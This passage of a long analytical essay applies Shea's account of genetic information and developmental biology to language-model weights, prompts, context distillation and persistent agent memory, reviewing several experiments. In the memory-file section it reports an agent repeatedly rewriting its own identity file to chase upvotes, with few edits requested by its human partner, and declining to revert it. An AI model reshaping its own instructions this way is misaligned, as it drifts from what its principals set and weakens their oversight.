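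The account also requires that DNA as a whole have the function of passing on whatever traits selection has favored. Shea thinks it does, because evolution seems to have improved DNA for that purpose. Even single-celled organisms proofread and repair their DNA. The genetic code is also arranged so that the most common copying errors tend to produce chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage.

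Many causes of development fail these tests. A nutrient that was always in the ostrich's diet may be necessary for its skin, but it doesn't serve as a sign in development, because it never varied. A gene that became common by chance has no content, however strong its effects. But some non-genetic resources may pass, including certain inherited chemical marks and human imitation. Shea offers developmental systems theorists a better version of their thesis, that some non-genetic factors, though not all, have the special property of genes.

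Shea thinks that organisms read cues from their environment as well as what they inherit. Water fleas grow armor when they detect a chemical trace of predators. Some female aphids develop wings when their host plant declines, while in certain males wings depend on a genetic difference. Shea cites models by Leimar and colleagues in which selection can make such a switch depend on genes, an environmental cue or both, according to how reliable each is.

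The weakest part of Shea's account is the consumer, the system that is supposed to read the genes. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called it an "adventurous" step to treat all the complex processes of development as one system that reads messages. *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* replies to Shea and concludes that no acts of reading occur in development. Shea uses "reading" to mean only that development has evolved to react to a sign in a suitable way because of what the sign correlates with. Even so, an account that depends on reading is weaker if the only reader is the entire process the account is supposed to explain.

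### Whether training gives weights a message

Weights satisfy the consumer condition more easily than genes do. An individual animal has only one genotype, so Shea has to look across evolutionary time to find a range of signs for development to respond to. The software that runs a language model can load different sets of weights, and its function is to turn each set into the corresponding behavior.

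The weights also have a history of the right general kind. They correlate with regularities in the training text, and training gave them their present values because those values predicted the text well or earned rewards. But a training step computes a direction and moves the weights that way, rather than selecting among competing variants. Shea's conditions refer to evolutionary functions. It is reasonable to extend them to weights, but doing so means accepting that training or human design can also give something a function.

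Copying weights closely parallels DNA's general job of passing on selected traits, because developers copy them so that every machine will run a model with the dispositions that training produced. Shea compares inheritance to cable television, in which one signal travels down a street and branches off to a decoder in each home. The comparison arguably fits weights copied to thousands of machines even better than it fits a family line.

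The content belongs to the weights as a whole because developers copy them as a complete set. Shea similarly assigns content to whole genomes in organisms that reproduce asexually, but to individual genes in those that reproduce sexually. Suppose a shop trains a model on its own records, which show that the shop closes at nine, and later starts closing at eight. The weights still lead the model to answer "nine", just as the ostrich's genes would still produce calluses in the old places. The model would be working as training shaped it to, but with information that is now false.

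The claim that a network's weights are a message about something is different from the claim that a trained network represents things in its activations. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that connectionist networks, the broad family that includes language models, undermine the assumption that content must explain how a new representation develops. A network might therefore come to represent shops and closing times without its weights being a message about them. Whether the weights are such a message depends on the system that uses them and on their history, so researchers can't settle the question by finding representations inside the model.

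A system prompt can pass the same tests. Suppose a company tries several versions, keeps the one that works best and starts every conversation with it. That prompt has a history of selection, each new instance receives it, and the model has learned to respond differently to different prompts. A user's one-off question is more like the chemical in the water flea's pond, which the animal reads but doesn't inherit. Electricity is like the ostrich's nutrient, which is necessary but isn't read. So Shea's account distinguishes weights from the power supply, but not from every prompt.

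Shea also holds that inheritance can run through culture. In *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (2012), he argues that people rely on information that cultural processes have accumulated and that no one could discover alone. Much training text is information of this kind, so the weights may pass on messages that human culture had already selected, along with whatever training added.

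Shea's account separates what weights are for from what they merely cause. Griffiths's causal reading applies equally to refusals and jailbroken answers, whereas on Shea's account, if training rewarded refusing, a jailbroken answer is a failure to carry out an instruction, as when disease keeps an ostrich chick from growing calluses. Shea's account also excludes some of what the genome view attributes to the weights. If a model is blunt or anxious only as a side effect of training for something else, that temperament is no more part of the message than a gene that spread by luck, even if it appears in every conversation.

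## Whether a prompt does what an environment does in development

A prompt can control a model's reply very finely, but that doesn't settle whether it acts as an environment does when an organism develops. An environment can help form an organism, or it can elicit behavior from one that already exists. In Cooper and Zubek's experiment, the cage the rats grew up in played the first role, and the maze the experimenters later put them in played the second. The environment term in the formula phenotype = *f*(genotype, environment) can cover both.

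Norms of reaction usually concern influences during development, such as food, temperature and upbringing, or the cage an animal is raised in. If a prompt is more like the maze the animal is later tested in, then the pirate and the poison-control assistant are two responses from the same trained model, and comparing them to twins who grew up apart is misleading.

As a rough test, an influence has helped to construct an organism, rather than only acting as a signal, if it changes how the organism responds to other things after the influence is gone. Rats from the dull line that grew up among many objects made fewer errors in the maze, where those objects were absent. Most cases are clear, but one bad fright can leave a lasting memory, and the chemical that makes a water flea grow armor is both a signal and a cause of growth.

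### What lasts in a conversation

Across conversations, a prompt looks like a stimulus, because the next conversation begins with the same weights and none of the earlier text. A user who spends an evening getting a model to talk like a pirate will find no trace of it in a new conversation the next morning, unless some software saved a note.

The case for development is better within a conversation. A system prompt affects every later reply, including replies to questions its writer never considered. The model's replies also join the context, so an early joke makes later jokes more likely. Lehrman's point that the same event has different effects at different stages holds here too. The message "Are you sure?" produces a different reply after a sum than after a diagnosis, and by the fiftieth exchange its effect depends on the previous forty-nine. Order matters as well. A model told that a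 document is a forgery before reading it is in a different position from one told after it has summarized the document as genuine.

Yet the early text is still present when it has these effects, because the model computes each new token from the whole context. Software usually stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but this doesn't change what the model computes. The system prompt is therefore present when the model writes its fiftieth reply, whereas the cage was not present in the maze. An operator can also delete an early message from the record, and the model will continue as if nobody had sent it, apart from whatever its own later replies took from it, but nobody can remove a week from a rat's upbringing.

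Only the text grows over a long conversation, and anyone can copy it, cut it, or paste it into a conversation with a different model. Some biological responses are nearly this reversible. Skin darkens in the sun and fades in winter, though the tan lasts for a while after the exposure ends.

### Context as a change of weights

The argument that a prompt is only a stimulus relies on the weights staying fixed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) complicate this argument in *Learning without training*, where they prove that a model reading a context gives the same output as a model with slightly different weights and no context.

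Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from the rest of the context into the list of numbers for the current token. A feedforward network then multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, *W*, and processes the result further. Let *z* be the list that reaches *W* when the context is missing, and *z* + *d* the list that reaches it when the context is there, so that *d* is everything the context contributes. The network computes

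*W*(*z* + *d*) = *Wz* + *Wd*

To get the same result from *z* alone, the weights would need an extra matrix Δ*W* for which Δ*Wz* = *Wd*. This one works:

Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*z*ᵀ / ‖*z*‖²

Here *z*ᵀ is *z* written as a row, and ‖*z*‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries, which equals *z*ᵀ*z*. Multiplying Δ*W* by *z* therefore cancels the denominator and leaves *Wd*, so that

(*W* + Δ*W*)*z* = *Wz* + *Wd* = *W*(*z* + *d*)

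Many other matrices would work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For example, suppose *W* is the single row (1, 1), which adds the two numbers it receives. For one token, *z* = (1, 2) and the context adds *d* = (2, 1). The output is 3 without the context and 6 with it. The formula gives Δ*W* = 3 × (1, 2) / 5 = (0.6, 1.2), so the new weights are (1.6, 2.2). Applied to *z* alone, they give 1.6 + 4.4 = 6, the same output the original weights give with the context.

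A second token has *z* = (2, −1), and the same context adds (1, 0) to it. Its output should rise from 1 to 2, but the new weights leave it at 3.2 − 2.2 = 1. The weight change that reproduced the context's effect on the first token has no effect on the second, which needs its own Δ*W*. A context therefore corresponds to a different weight change for each token.

Dherin and colleagues call these changes implicit because no computer carries them out. The model uses its original weights and the context, and the altered weights describe a different computation that would give the same result. No change to the weights remains when the conversation ends.

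### How much the equivalence proves

The algebra holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a model before training. It requires only that a matrix multiplies an input and that the context changes that input. Putting a bowl on a kitchen scale can change the reading as much as moving its zero point would, but the bowl doesn't adjust the scale. So the algebra alone is no evidence that a prompt develops a model.

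The researchers also showed that the implicit changes made as the model reads each context token have the form of gradient descent, the step-by-step correction used in training. They point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written in that form if one is free to choose a suitable loss for each step. Whether the model can be said to train itself while reading therefore depends on whether the loss has anything to do with the task.

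Two pieces of evidence suggest that a prompt can act like fine-tuning on the examples it contains. In a simplified attention layer with hand-picked weights, the prompt's implicit change to the weights equals exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of those examples. This proves that such a model is possible, but not that training produces one. In the second case, researchers gave examples as context to a transformer trained to work out linear functions, and calculated the implicit weight changes. Separately, they fine-tuned its feedforward weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error on new cases in a similar way, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in much the same direction.

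In another experiment on linear functions, each further example in the context changed the implicit weights less than the one before, until the changes approached zero. The most likely reason is that once a few points have fixed a line, further points on the same line add no information. The pattern resembles the way a young animal is easier to shape than an old one, but it probably has a simpler cause.

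Later work extends the identity to realistic models. In a real block, part of the input bypasses the feedforward network and carries the context with it, so the identity needs a second correction. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) proved a version for every position in the text and every block, with the layers arranged much as developers arrange them. They tested it on a five-layer transformer, again with linear functions, and list as a limitation that they consider only one step of generation.

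Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered the designs behind openly available model families such as Gemma and Llama. They prompted two small Gemma 3 models to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the point of view of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and altered the weights to replace it. The altered models produced nearly the same scores and the same tokens as the originals. But the software had to calculate new weights for every token to incorporate the prompt and all the words so far. The calculation can also become unstable when the computer stores numbers with few digits.

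Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many sets of changes would give the same output, and that changing only the last layer could in theory reproduce the effect of the whole context. They spread small changes over all the layers because such changes are easier to interpret and compute. The place where a prompt "changes the weights" therefore depends on which solution a researcher picks, unlike a scar, which has a definite location on an organism.

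### Making the change last

A prompt would act much more like construction if its effect could stay in the weights after the text was gone. Dherin and colleagues tried replacing the separate weight changes for each token with one fixed change that matched them as closely as possible over a set of sample questions. In a one-block transformer, the fixed version worked better on new questions as the sample grew to 100. They think an exact fixed version is impossible for transformers in general.

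Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed this into a method for a real language model, the version of Gemma 3 with about a billion weights. For each example, they ran the model with and without an instruction and measured the difference between the two runs at every layer. They used these differences to calculate a single change to the weights. The table compares the model's accuracy with the instruction in the context to its accuracy with the changed weights and no instruction.

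| Task | Instruction in context | Altered weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply short lists of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French word to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to its capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up an entry in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

Mazzawi and colleagues describe performance on translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting. That is fair for translation, but the altered model lost about two-fifths of its correct answers on capitals. The dictionary task is the most interesting because the entries were made up, so the model can't have learned them in training. The alteration stored up to four entries perfectly, but its accuracy slipped as the dictionary grew. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers asked for the entries in a different form from the one they had used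 to calculate the alteration, because the weights had stored the form of the question along with the facts.

Developers more often reach the same goal by further training, a technique called context distillation. They run the model with a prompt and record the probabilities it gives for each next token. Then they train a copy, which doesn't see the prompt, to give those probabilities. The loss at each position is

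loss = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

where the sum runs over all tokens, *p* is the probability from the original model with the prompt, and *q* is the probability from the copy without it. The loss is zero when the two match.

In the mushroom example, the pirate prompt gave "Please", "Sure" and "Arr" probabilities of about 4, 11 and 84 percent. Suppose that without a prompt, the copy starts with 40, 50 and 10 percent. The loss is about 1.54, nearly all of it because the copy gives "Arr" too low a probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and if it succeeds, the copy will talk like a pirate without the prompt, so a persona that the old weights displayed in one context becomes the new weights' default.

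### Waddington's flies

Context distillation resembles genetic assimilation in biology. In both, a trait that at first depends on something external later appears without it. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* describes the classic experiment, which Waddington published in 1953. He exposed fruit fly pupae to a heat shock, and some developed wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies and eventually produced a line that lacked cross-veins even without the shock.

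Despite the resemblance, distillation works by a different mechanism from Waddington's experiment. The usual explanation of his result is that the flies already differed genetically in how readily they lost the veins, and that selective breeding brought the relevant genes together until the heat was unnecessary. The heat itself did not change the DNA. Distillation starts with one model, not a varied population, and calculates which way to move each weight to make the output more like the prompted output.

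The heat shock also carries no information about veins and only triggers a response the flies were already capable of. A prompt, by contrast, can contain an invented dictionary, and training can move its entries into the weights. This is closer to the old idea that parents pass on traits they have acquired, so that a blacksmith's children inherit his strong arms. Waddington's experiment can look like an example of this, but selection explains the result. Distillation does pass on something acquired, because every instance that runs on the new weights starts with what the earlier model had only while it was reading the prompt.

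If weights correspond to a brain, then distillation is ordinary learning and can be explained without any special process from evolutionary biology. It resembles the way a cook who follows a written recipe often enough stops needing to read it.

### When training favors context

Training can also move a skill from the context into the weights without anyone arranging it. In the same study of transformers, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Alexander Ku and two colleagues tested when this happens. Evolutionary theory predicts that organisms will evolve fixed traits where conditions stay the same over generations, and plastic traits, which depend on the surroundings, where conditions change and reliable cues indicate how. The researchers asked whether training on text-like prompts follows the same rule.

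One of the two tasks used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labeled characters, then a third picture of one of them, and asked for its label. A small transformer could copy the label from the prompt or, if it had memorized the labels during training, answer from its weights. The researchers varied how likely each label was to stay the same from one training step to the next (the stability of the environment) and how often the labels in the prompt were correct (the reliability of the cue). In the other task, the prompt gave ten points on a wave and the model had to predict another. The wave could drift during training, and the points could be noisy.

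After training, they gave the model prompts that contradicted what its weights had stored, and measured how far its answer was from each source:

context score = error against the weights' answer / (error against the context's answer + error against the weights' answer)

If the answer differs by 0.1 from what the context implies and by 0.9 from what the weights imply, the score is 0.9 and the model is relying mostly on the context. A score near 0 means the prompt had almost no effect on the answer.

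Over 273 combinations of settings, with three training runs each, the results mostly followed the biological rule. The models came to rely on their weights in stable environments and on the prompt in changeable ones with reliable cues. With the characters, however, when the labels in the prompt were always correct, the models kept copying them even though the labels never changed. In animals, theory predicts that selection removes plasticity in such conditions because maintaining it takes resources. A transformer may need almost no resources to keep the ability to read its prompt, or memorizing 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worthwhile.

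The models began with whichever strategy was easier to learn. On the characters, in a stable environment, they first copied from the prompt and later shifted toward their weights, which the researchers compare to genetic assimilation. On the waves, with moderate stability, they did the reverse. The researchers tested whether ease of learning set the order by cutting the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing much easier. The models then began with their weights and turned to the prompt later.

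The study used four-layer models on artificial tasks, and the researchers state that they compare only the function of the two kinds of adaptation, not the mechanisms. If the rule carries over to language models, it would explain why one set of weights gives the same capital of France in every conversation but takes its persona from the prompt. In the training text, the capital hardly ever changes, while the speaker changes from one document to the next and the document usually shows who is speaking. The study did not test this explanation.

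The study is evidence about only one of an environment's two roles, that of supplying a cue. Each prompt contains both the cue and the question, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. A water flea that has grown armor, by contrast, keeps it for a while even if the predator leaves. These models respond to a cue without building anything, so they are plastic in the way a reflex is, although they acquired the reflex through training.

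### Agents that keep files

An agent with memory files comes much closer to development. The notes it writes on Monday can change what it does on Friday, when it may rewrite them. A rat pup is in a similar loop, since its urine affects how its mother licks it, and the licking affects how it develops.

Agents often write such files when people let them. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) covers three agents that ran on the chat service Discord for 22 days. Over 335 sessions, they edited text files 707 times and wrote to MEMORY.md, the file for long-term memory, 71 times, or about once every five sessions.

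The agent described earlier, which made 12 of the 14 changes to its identity file in 30 days, is one example of this kind of drift. Jeong opens *Model Medicine* with it and cites no source for it there. He says the agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, and used a standard programmers' tool to compare successive versions of the file, SOUL.md. The evidence for the edits is therefore the agent's own report of that comparison.

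A better-documented case of the same kind appears in *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), which presents 20 clinical-style reports on AI behavior, eight from agents in everyday use. M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026) describes Hazel_OC, an agent on Moltbook that examined 23 edits to its SOUL.md over four weeks and sorted them by what had prompted each one.

| What prompted the edit | Edits | Share |
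|---|---|---|
| Posts that had earned many upvotes | 11 | 48% |
| Security problems | 5 | 22% |
| A request from its human partner | 4 | 17% |
| No outside trigger | 3 | 13% |

The report doesn't say whether Hazel_OC is the agent in *Model Medicine*, and the totals differ, so the two accounts may or may not describe the same case. The proportions are similar, though. The human asked for 4 of 23 edits in one account and made 2 of 14 in the other.

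One instruction in the file went through four versions. In the first week it was "Be helpful and accurate." After a post with strong opinions scored three times the agent's average, the instruction became to have opinions, with permission to disagree. A popular complaint about flattery led to an instruction to skip phrases such as "Great question!" By the fourth week, after posts in two languages had drawn 40 percent more comments, the file had an instruction in Chinese to use a gentle and natural tone. Each version shaped the agent's posts, and the votes on those posts led to the next version.

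The case is development in Lehrman's sense. It is also a bit like selection, since the agent kept the traits that earned votes, and the case report compares the votes to evolutionary fitness. But embryos of the same species go through their stages in much the same order, and there is no evidence that other agents on Moltbook would follow a sequence like this one.

The evidence is thin in other ways. The M-CARE (2026) case index labels the Moltbook observations as self-reported and their attribution as uncertain. A version record can establish what changed and when, but it was the agent who decided that upvotes had caused eleven of the edits. The report also doesn't name the model behind Hazel_OC, so a change of weights during those four weeks can't be ruled out as part of the cause. One of the treatments it proposes is hiding the vote counts while an agent edits its file. This would also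 test whether the votes drive the edits, because an agent that kept drifting in the same direction without seeing the votes would not be following them.

An animal can forget, but it doesn't have to reload its upbringing each day. Even the most persistent file works only when it is loaded into the context, and loading can fail. According to M-CARE's *Context Anosognosia and Identity Gradient* (2026), Hazel_OC checked 30 of its sessions and found that on average a third of the material it should have loaded was missing, without any warning. MEMORY.md was the file most often cut short.

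Files can also let an agent continue after interruptions that would kill an organism. M-CARE's *Substrate-Independent Identity and Self-Organized Core Layering* (2026) describes the same agent over 30 days and more than 700 restarts. The agent kept daily notes for a week, refreshed a store of selected ideas every 30 days, and kept decisions about its own behavior permanently. Like development, this scheme separates passing experience from lasting change, though M-CARE can't determine whether the agent, its human partner or the platform designed it.

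The most important difference from development is that an agent's history can be undone. Hazel_OC could have restored the first week's file with one command, but chose not to because it thought this would make it less interesting and less effective. A researcher could also run the same weights with the first week's file and with the fourth week's, and ask both the same questions. Comparing the answers would show how much the edits had changed the agent's conduct, which can't be learned from reading the file.

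## Experiments that run different models in different contexts

Researchers can compare an agent's first-week file with its fourth-week file using only one set of weights. To learn whether a change of context affects different models differently, they have to run several models through the same contexts, just as Cooper and Zubek put two lines of rats in several kinds of cage.

### Agora-12

Jeong took his genotype names from Agora-12, the simulated economy in which agents trade, negotiate and form alliances to survive. He ran 720 agents through 60 experiments, using EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, and recorded 24,923 decisions. After a baseline round, he reassigned the agents' positions and personas and changed their surroundings.

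His main test was an analysis of variance, which divided the variation in survival rate among the model, the language of the simulation, their interaction and a remainder. The F value compares the variation between groups with the variation among runs within a group, so a factor with no effect should give an F near 1. The model was the strongest predictor (F = 9.20, p = 0.00005). Language alone made no clear difference (p = 0.235), but the interaction did (F = 2.99, p = 0.039). Changing the language therefore probably helped some models and hurt others.

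These p-values are consistent with an analysis of 60 survival rates, one per experiment, grouped by model (four) and language (two). If that was the design, the model accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in survival, the interaction between model and language for 10 percent, language for less than 2 percent, and everything else for 58 percent.

The genome analogy predicts this interaction, but the evidence for it is modest. Chance alone would produce a p-value this low about once in 25 tests, and an experiment with languages, positions and personas offers several interactions to test. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a change of language raises one model's survival from 50 to 73 percent and another's from 90 to 96. The effects differ in percentage points (23 and 6), but the odds of survival (survivors divided by deaths) rise by a factor of about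 2.7 for both models, so there is no interaction on that scale.

An agent's starting position explained up to 49.5 percent of the variation in behavior, more than any other single factor. This figure can't be compared with the shares above, because those concern survival rather than behavior and "up to" suggests the largest of several estimates. Jeong later wrote in *M-CARE* that Agora-12 had changed several variables at once, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of any one layer of instructions or surroundings. He now ranks the data with clinical case reports, which can suggest hypotheses but not validate a test. AI agents running on Claude and Gemini models did much of the analysis, and both families were among the subjects.

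### An index of 950

In the most striking result, 95 percent of Mistral agents survived when given a citizen persona, and 15 percent survived when given a merchant persona. Chance can't explain a gap that large unless the groups were tiny.

Jeong summarizes such gaps in a Persona Sensitivity Index, defined as the difference between the best and worst survival rates across personas. By that definition Mistral should score 80 and no model could score more than 100, but he gives Mistral 950. He may have divided the two rates instead of subtracting them. If one persona left no survivors and the software used 0.1 percent to avoid dividing by zero, a best rate of 95 percent would give 95 / 0.1 = 950. This is a guess, though he says elsewhere that Mistral's survival fell to near zero under some instructions.

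Whether the score is a difference or a ratio matters most for Haiku, which scores 1.66. If it is a difference, Haiku's best and worst personas were less than two percentage points apart. If it is a ratio, the best persona had 66 percent more survivors than the worst, for example 83 percent survival against 50 percent. Jeong's description of Haiku as heavily canalized is based partly on this score.

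His other two indices are easier to interpret but also have problems. The Core Plasticity Index uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much a model's mix of actions changes between conditions. Mistral has the highest value, 0.057. A model with two possible actions would have a divergence of 0.057 bits if it chose the first 64 percent of the time in one condition and 36 percent in another, so Mistral's value is compatible with a noticeable change in behavior. The Shell Permeability Index is the share of a model's valid actions that follow its instructions. It can't separate obedience from coincidence, because an agent told to be a merchant might have traded without the instruction.

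A cleaner experiment in *M-CARE* tests whether Haiku really ignores its instructions. In each round of a repeated game, two instances of Haiku 4.5 each chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 3 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. In ten matches without strategic instructions, both instances cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds. In ten others, one instance was told to win and be aggressive, and the other was told to defend carefully. Both defected in most of those rounds, although neither instruction mentioned defecting.

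So Haiku can respond strongly to instructions, unless the Haiku in Agora-12 was a very different model. Jeong didn't specify its version. The response also depends on the game. On Jeong's scale for how far instructions override default behavior, the repeated game scores 0.75, poker about 0.65 and chess 0.10.

### What survived the reruns

*Walkable Genotypes* (Jeong, 2026) tested whether its profiles held outside Agora-12 by putting Haiku and Gemini Flash in a milder simulation. Simulated creatures live through ten events, such as a storm or a discovery, and after each they rest, explore, speak, trade, support another creature or defend themselves. The events are meant to repeat exactly in every run, so that differences between runs come from the models.

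Early on, Jeong saw four patterns, each in one to three runs. He withdrew all four after repeating the experiments. None of them came from Agora-12.

| Early finding | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|
| Earlier experience changes how often creatures defend themselves | With three runs, experienced Haiku creatures defended more than new ones (13% against 3%); with five, less (4% against 8%) |
| Company stops creatures from defending themselves | Roughly true of Haiku (2%) but not of Flash (12%) |
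| Company turns their emotions from negative to positive | The emotion "loving", seen in the first run, appeared in none of five reruns |
| Haiku is a permissive judge and Flash a strict one | Only a weak trend over ten runs, with Haiku slightly stricter |

The finding that held up is that each model keeps its own style when it interacts with another model. Jeong noticed this while reanalyzing the second pattern, then tested it on three kinds of pair, with ten runs of each. The table gives average shares of actions, with a separate figure for each model when the two were identical.

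| Action | Haiku with Flash | Haiku with Haiku | Flash with Haiku | Flash with Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak or support | 50% | 76%, 73% | 19% | 33%, 19% |
| Explore | 33% | 9%, 16% | 60% | 44%, 48% |
| Defend | 2% | 7%, 3% | 12% | 13%, 21% |

Haiku was the more sociable model in every pairing, and Flash was the more exploratory. If the creatures had been dividing up roles, one Haiku in a pair of Haikus should have taken up exploring, but neither did. The two models' averages didn't overlap, though individual runs almost certainly did, since the standard deviations for exploring were as high as 18 points.

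Jeong also concludes that Haiku is insensitive to its partner and Flash sensitive, in line with their profiles from Agora-12, but his results suggest the opposite. Haiku's speaking and supporting rose by about 25 points when its partner was another Haiku instead of Flash, while Flash's rose by about 7 when its partner was another Flash instead of a different model. Jeong bases his conclusion on how much behavior varied from run to run, but the spread of Haiku's exploring changed significantly with its partner (p = 0.038), and the spread of Flash's did not (p = 0.13).

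Biologists commonly read the slope of a norm of reaction as plasticity and the variation around it as a sign of how canalized a trait is. Pertoldi, Bundgaard and colleagues (2014), in *The phenotypic variance gradient*, warn of problems with this and propose plotting variance against the mean. Variance and mean need to be read together because a rate, for example, has little room to vary near 0 or 100 percent, so a trait can look more canalized simply because its average has moved toward an extreme.

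Some of the difference in style between the two models could also come from the tools they ran in. Haiku ran through Anthropic's command-line tool and Flash through Google's, and each tool loaded its own identity file at every step, so the models may have read somewhat different text.

Flash also lost half of its profile in the milder simulation, where its idle rate was normal. Jeong had named its genotype the Glass Cannon because it obeyed instructions well but did nothing in 37.5 percent of its turns in Agora-12. He concludes that the genotype's fragility is expressed only under stress. A simpler description is that idleness was part of Flash's phenotype in Agora-12, and that its norm of reaction for idleness runs from low in the milder simulation to high in Agora-12.

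### Swapping the upbringing

Animal breeders and biologists separate the effects of birth parents and upbringing by swapping young between mothers, as with the deer mice that dig like their biological parents. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where models get their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people.

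One experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had shown opposite biases on some tests after instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Each model was trained on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination with different random seeds, and then measured on 32 biases.

Each bias score is the difference between a model's average answers to two versions of a question, scaled to run from −1 to 1. For anchoring, one version asks what level of funding the model would choose, and the other first asks whether it would choose more than 74 percent. The score is therefore a slope between two contexts, and a model's 32 scores are a small piece of its norm of reaction.

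The researchers then asked whether these lists were more alike in models that shared pretraining or in models that shared instruction data. One measure was the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
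| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining had a larger effect than instruction data, but the difference was small in absolute terms. Models with different pretraining were 12 percent farther apart than models with the same pretraining, compared with 4 percent for instruction data. When the researchers scored each scenario separately instead of averaging the scores for each bias, instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, though still a smaller one. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning adjusts them. Models that other developers had trained from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

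Random variation was considerable. The average scores of the three retrained copies correlated with those of the original finished model at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, though the researchers had used a training method that needed less compute and, for T5, a smaller dataset. A single training run is a poor guide to what a procedure tends to produce, much as one animal's traits are a poor guide to what its genotype tends to produce.

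The design can't show which aspect of pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. Similarly, swapping litters at birth can't separate the effects of genes from those of the womb. Training with less compute may also change a model less than full training would, which would bias the results toward pretraining.

If the weights are the genome, the experiment compares several genotypes, because each round of instruction tuning produces new weights. If the training procedure is the genome instead, the experiment is more like fostering, with the pretrained weights as what the model starts with and the instruction data as its upbringing. Either way, the study is about how weights acquire a norm of reaction, and it doesn't show how far a prompt could change the finished models' behavior.

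### How far a conversation moves the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) addresses that question for the default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. It links this persona to a direction in the model's activations, as other researchers have done for flattery. The model's position along that direction indicates how close it is to the assistant persona at a given moment.

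The paper calls that position "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can move a model away from the assistant end, and the model also drifts away in certain kinds of natural conversation.

The drift is stronger evidence against canalization than the deliberate prompting. A trait can be canalized at ordinary temperatures even if extreme heat disrupts it, so a persona that gives way only to a determined attacker might still count as canalized. A persona that slips in ordinary conversation is less canalized, at least for such conversations.

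Waddington pictured a canalized trait as a ball rolling down a deep valley, which returns to the bottom after a small push. To test whether a persona recovers in the same way, the push has to stop, but earlier messages stay in the context and keep influencing the model. A researcher could change the subject, say from the user's grief to a spreadsheet, and see whether the model moves back toward the assistant end. Deleting the earlier messages would then show how much of any remaining drift depended on them.

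Position on the axis also measures a model's activations rather than its behavior. A model might move far from the assistant's usual manner and still refuse the same requests. The axis is most informative about traits that researchers have shown to change with position on it.

### Why shares of variance don't travel

Agora-12's percentages and F values come from the analysis of variance, a technique developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher and long used in genetics. According to *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research*, the technique helped marginalize the norm of reaction. It also led to the concept of heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genotype.

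The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that such shares don't reveal how genes and environments cause a trait, because they depend on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". According to *Diversity and its causes*, Lewontin first attacked the psychologist Arthur Jensen's claim that genes explained a difference in average IQ between Black and white people, then turned to the general problem.

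In an invented example, two models play the repeated game. Model A cooperates in 95 percent of rounds without a competitive instruction and in 5 percent with one. Model B cooperates in 50 percent either way. Only the proportion of matches with the instruction changes.

| Matches with the instruction | Due to the model | Due to the instruction | Due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
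| One in ten | 47% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Half | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the model accounts for none of the variation, because both models cooperate half the time on average. The choice of model still matters, since in any one kind of match the two differ by 45 points. The two norms of reaction are the same in every row. Someone who knew them could calculate all three sets of shares, but the shares alone are not enough to work out the norms.

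The choice of models matters as much. When Jeong ran the game without strategic instructions, Mistral, EXAONE and Claude Sonnet cooperated in every round, and Haiku in about 95 percent. Someone who tested only those four would find that the choice of model hardly affects cooperation. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, reached mutual cooperation in only 52.8 percent of rounds, so adding it would make the choice of model look important.

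Published estimates of how much variation in language models' output comes from the prompt and how much from the model vary, as Lewontin's argument suggests they should. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured the same creative work for originality and fluency. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variation in originality and the choice of model explained 41 percent. For fluency, prompts explained 4 percent and the choice of model 51 percent. Differences among repeated answers from the same model accounted for 11 percent of the variation in originality and 34 percent in fluency.

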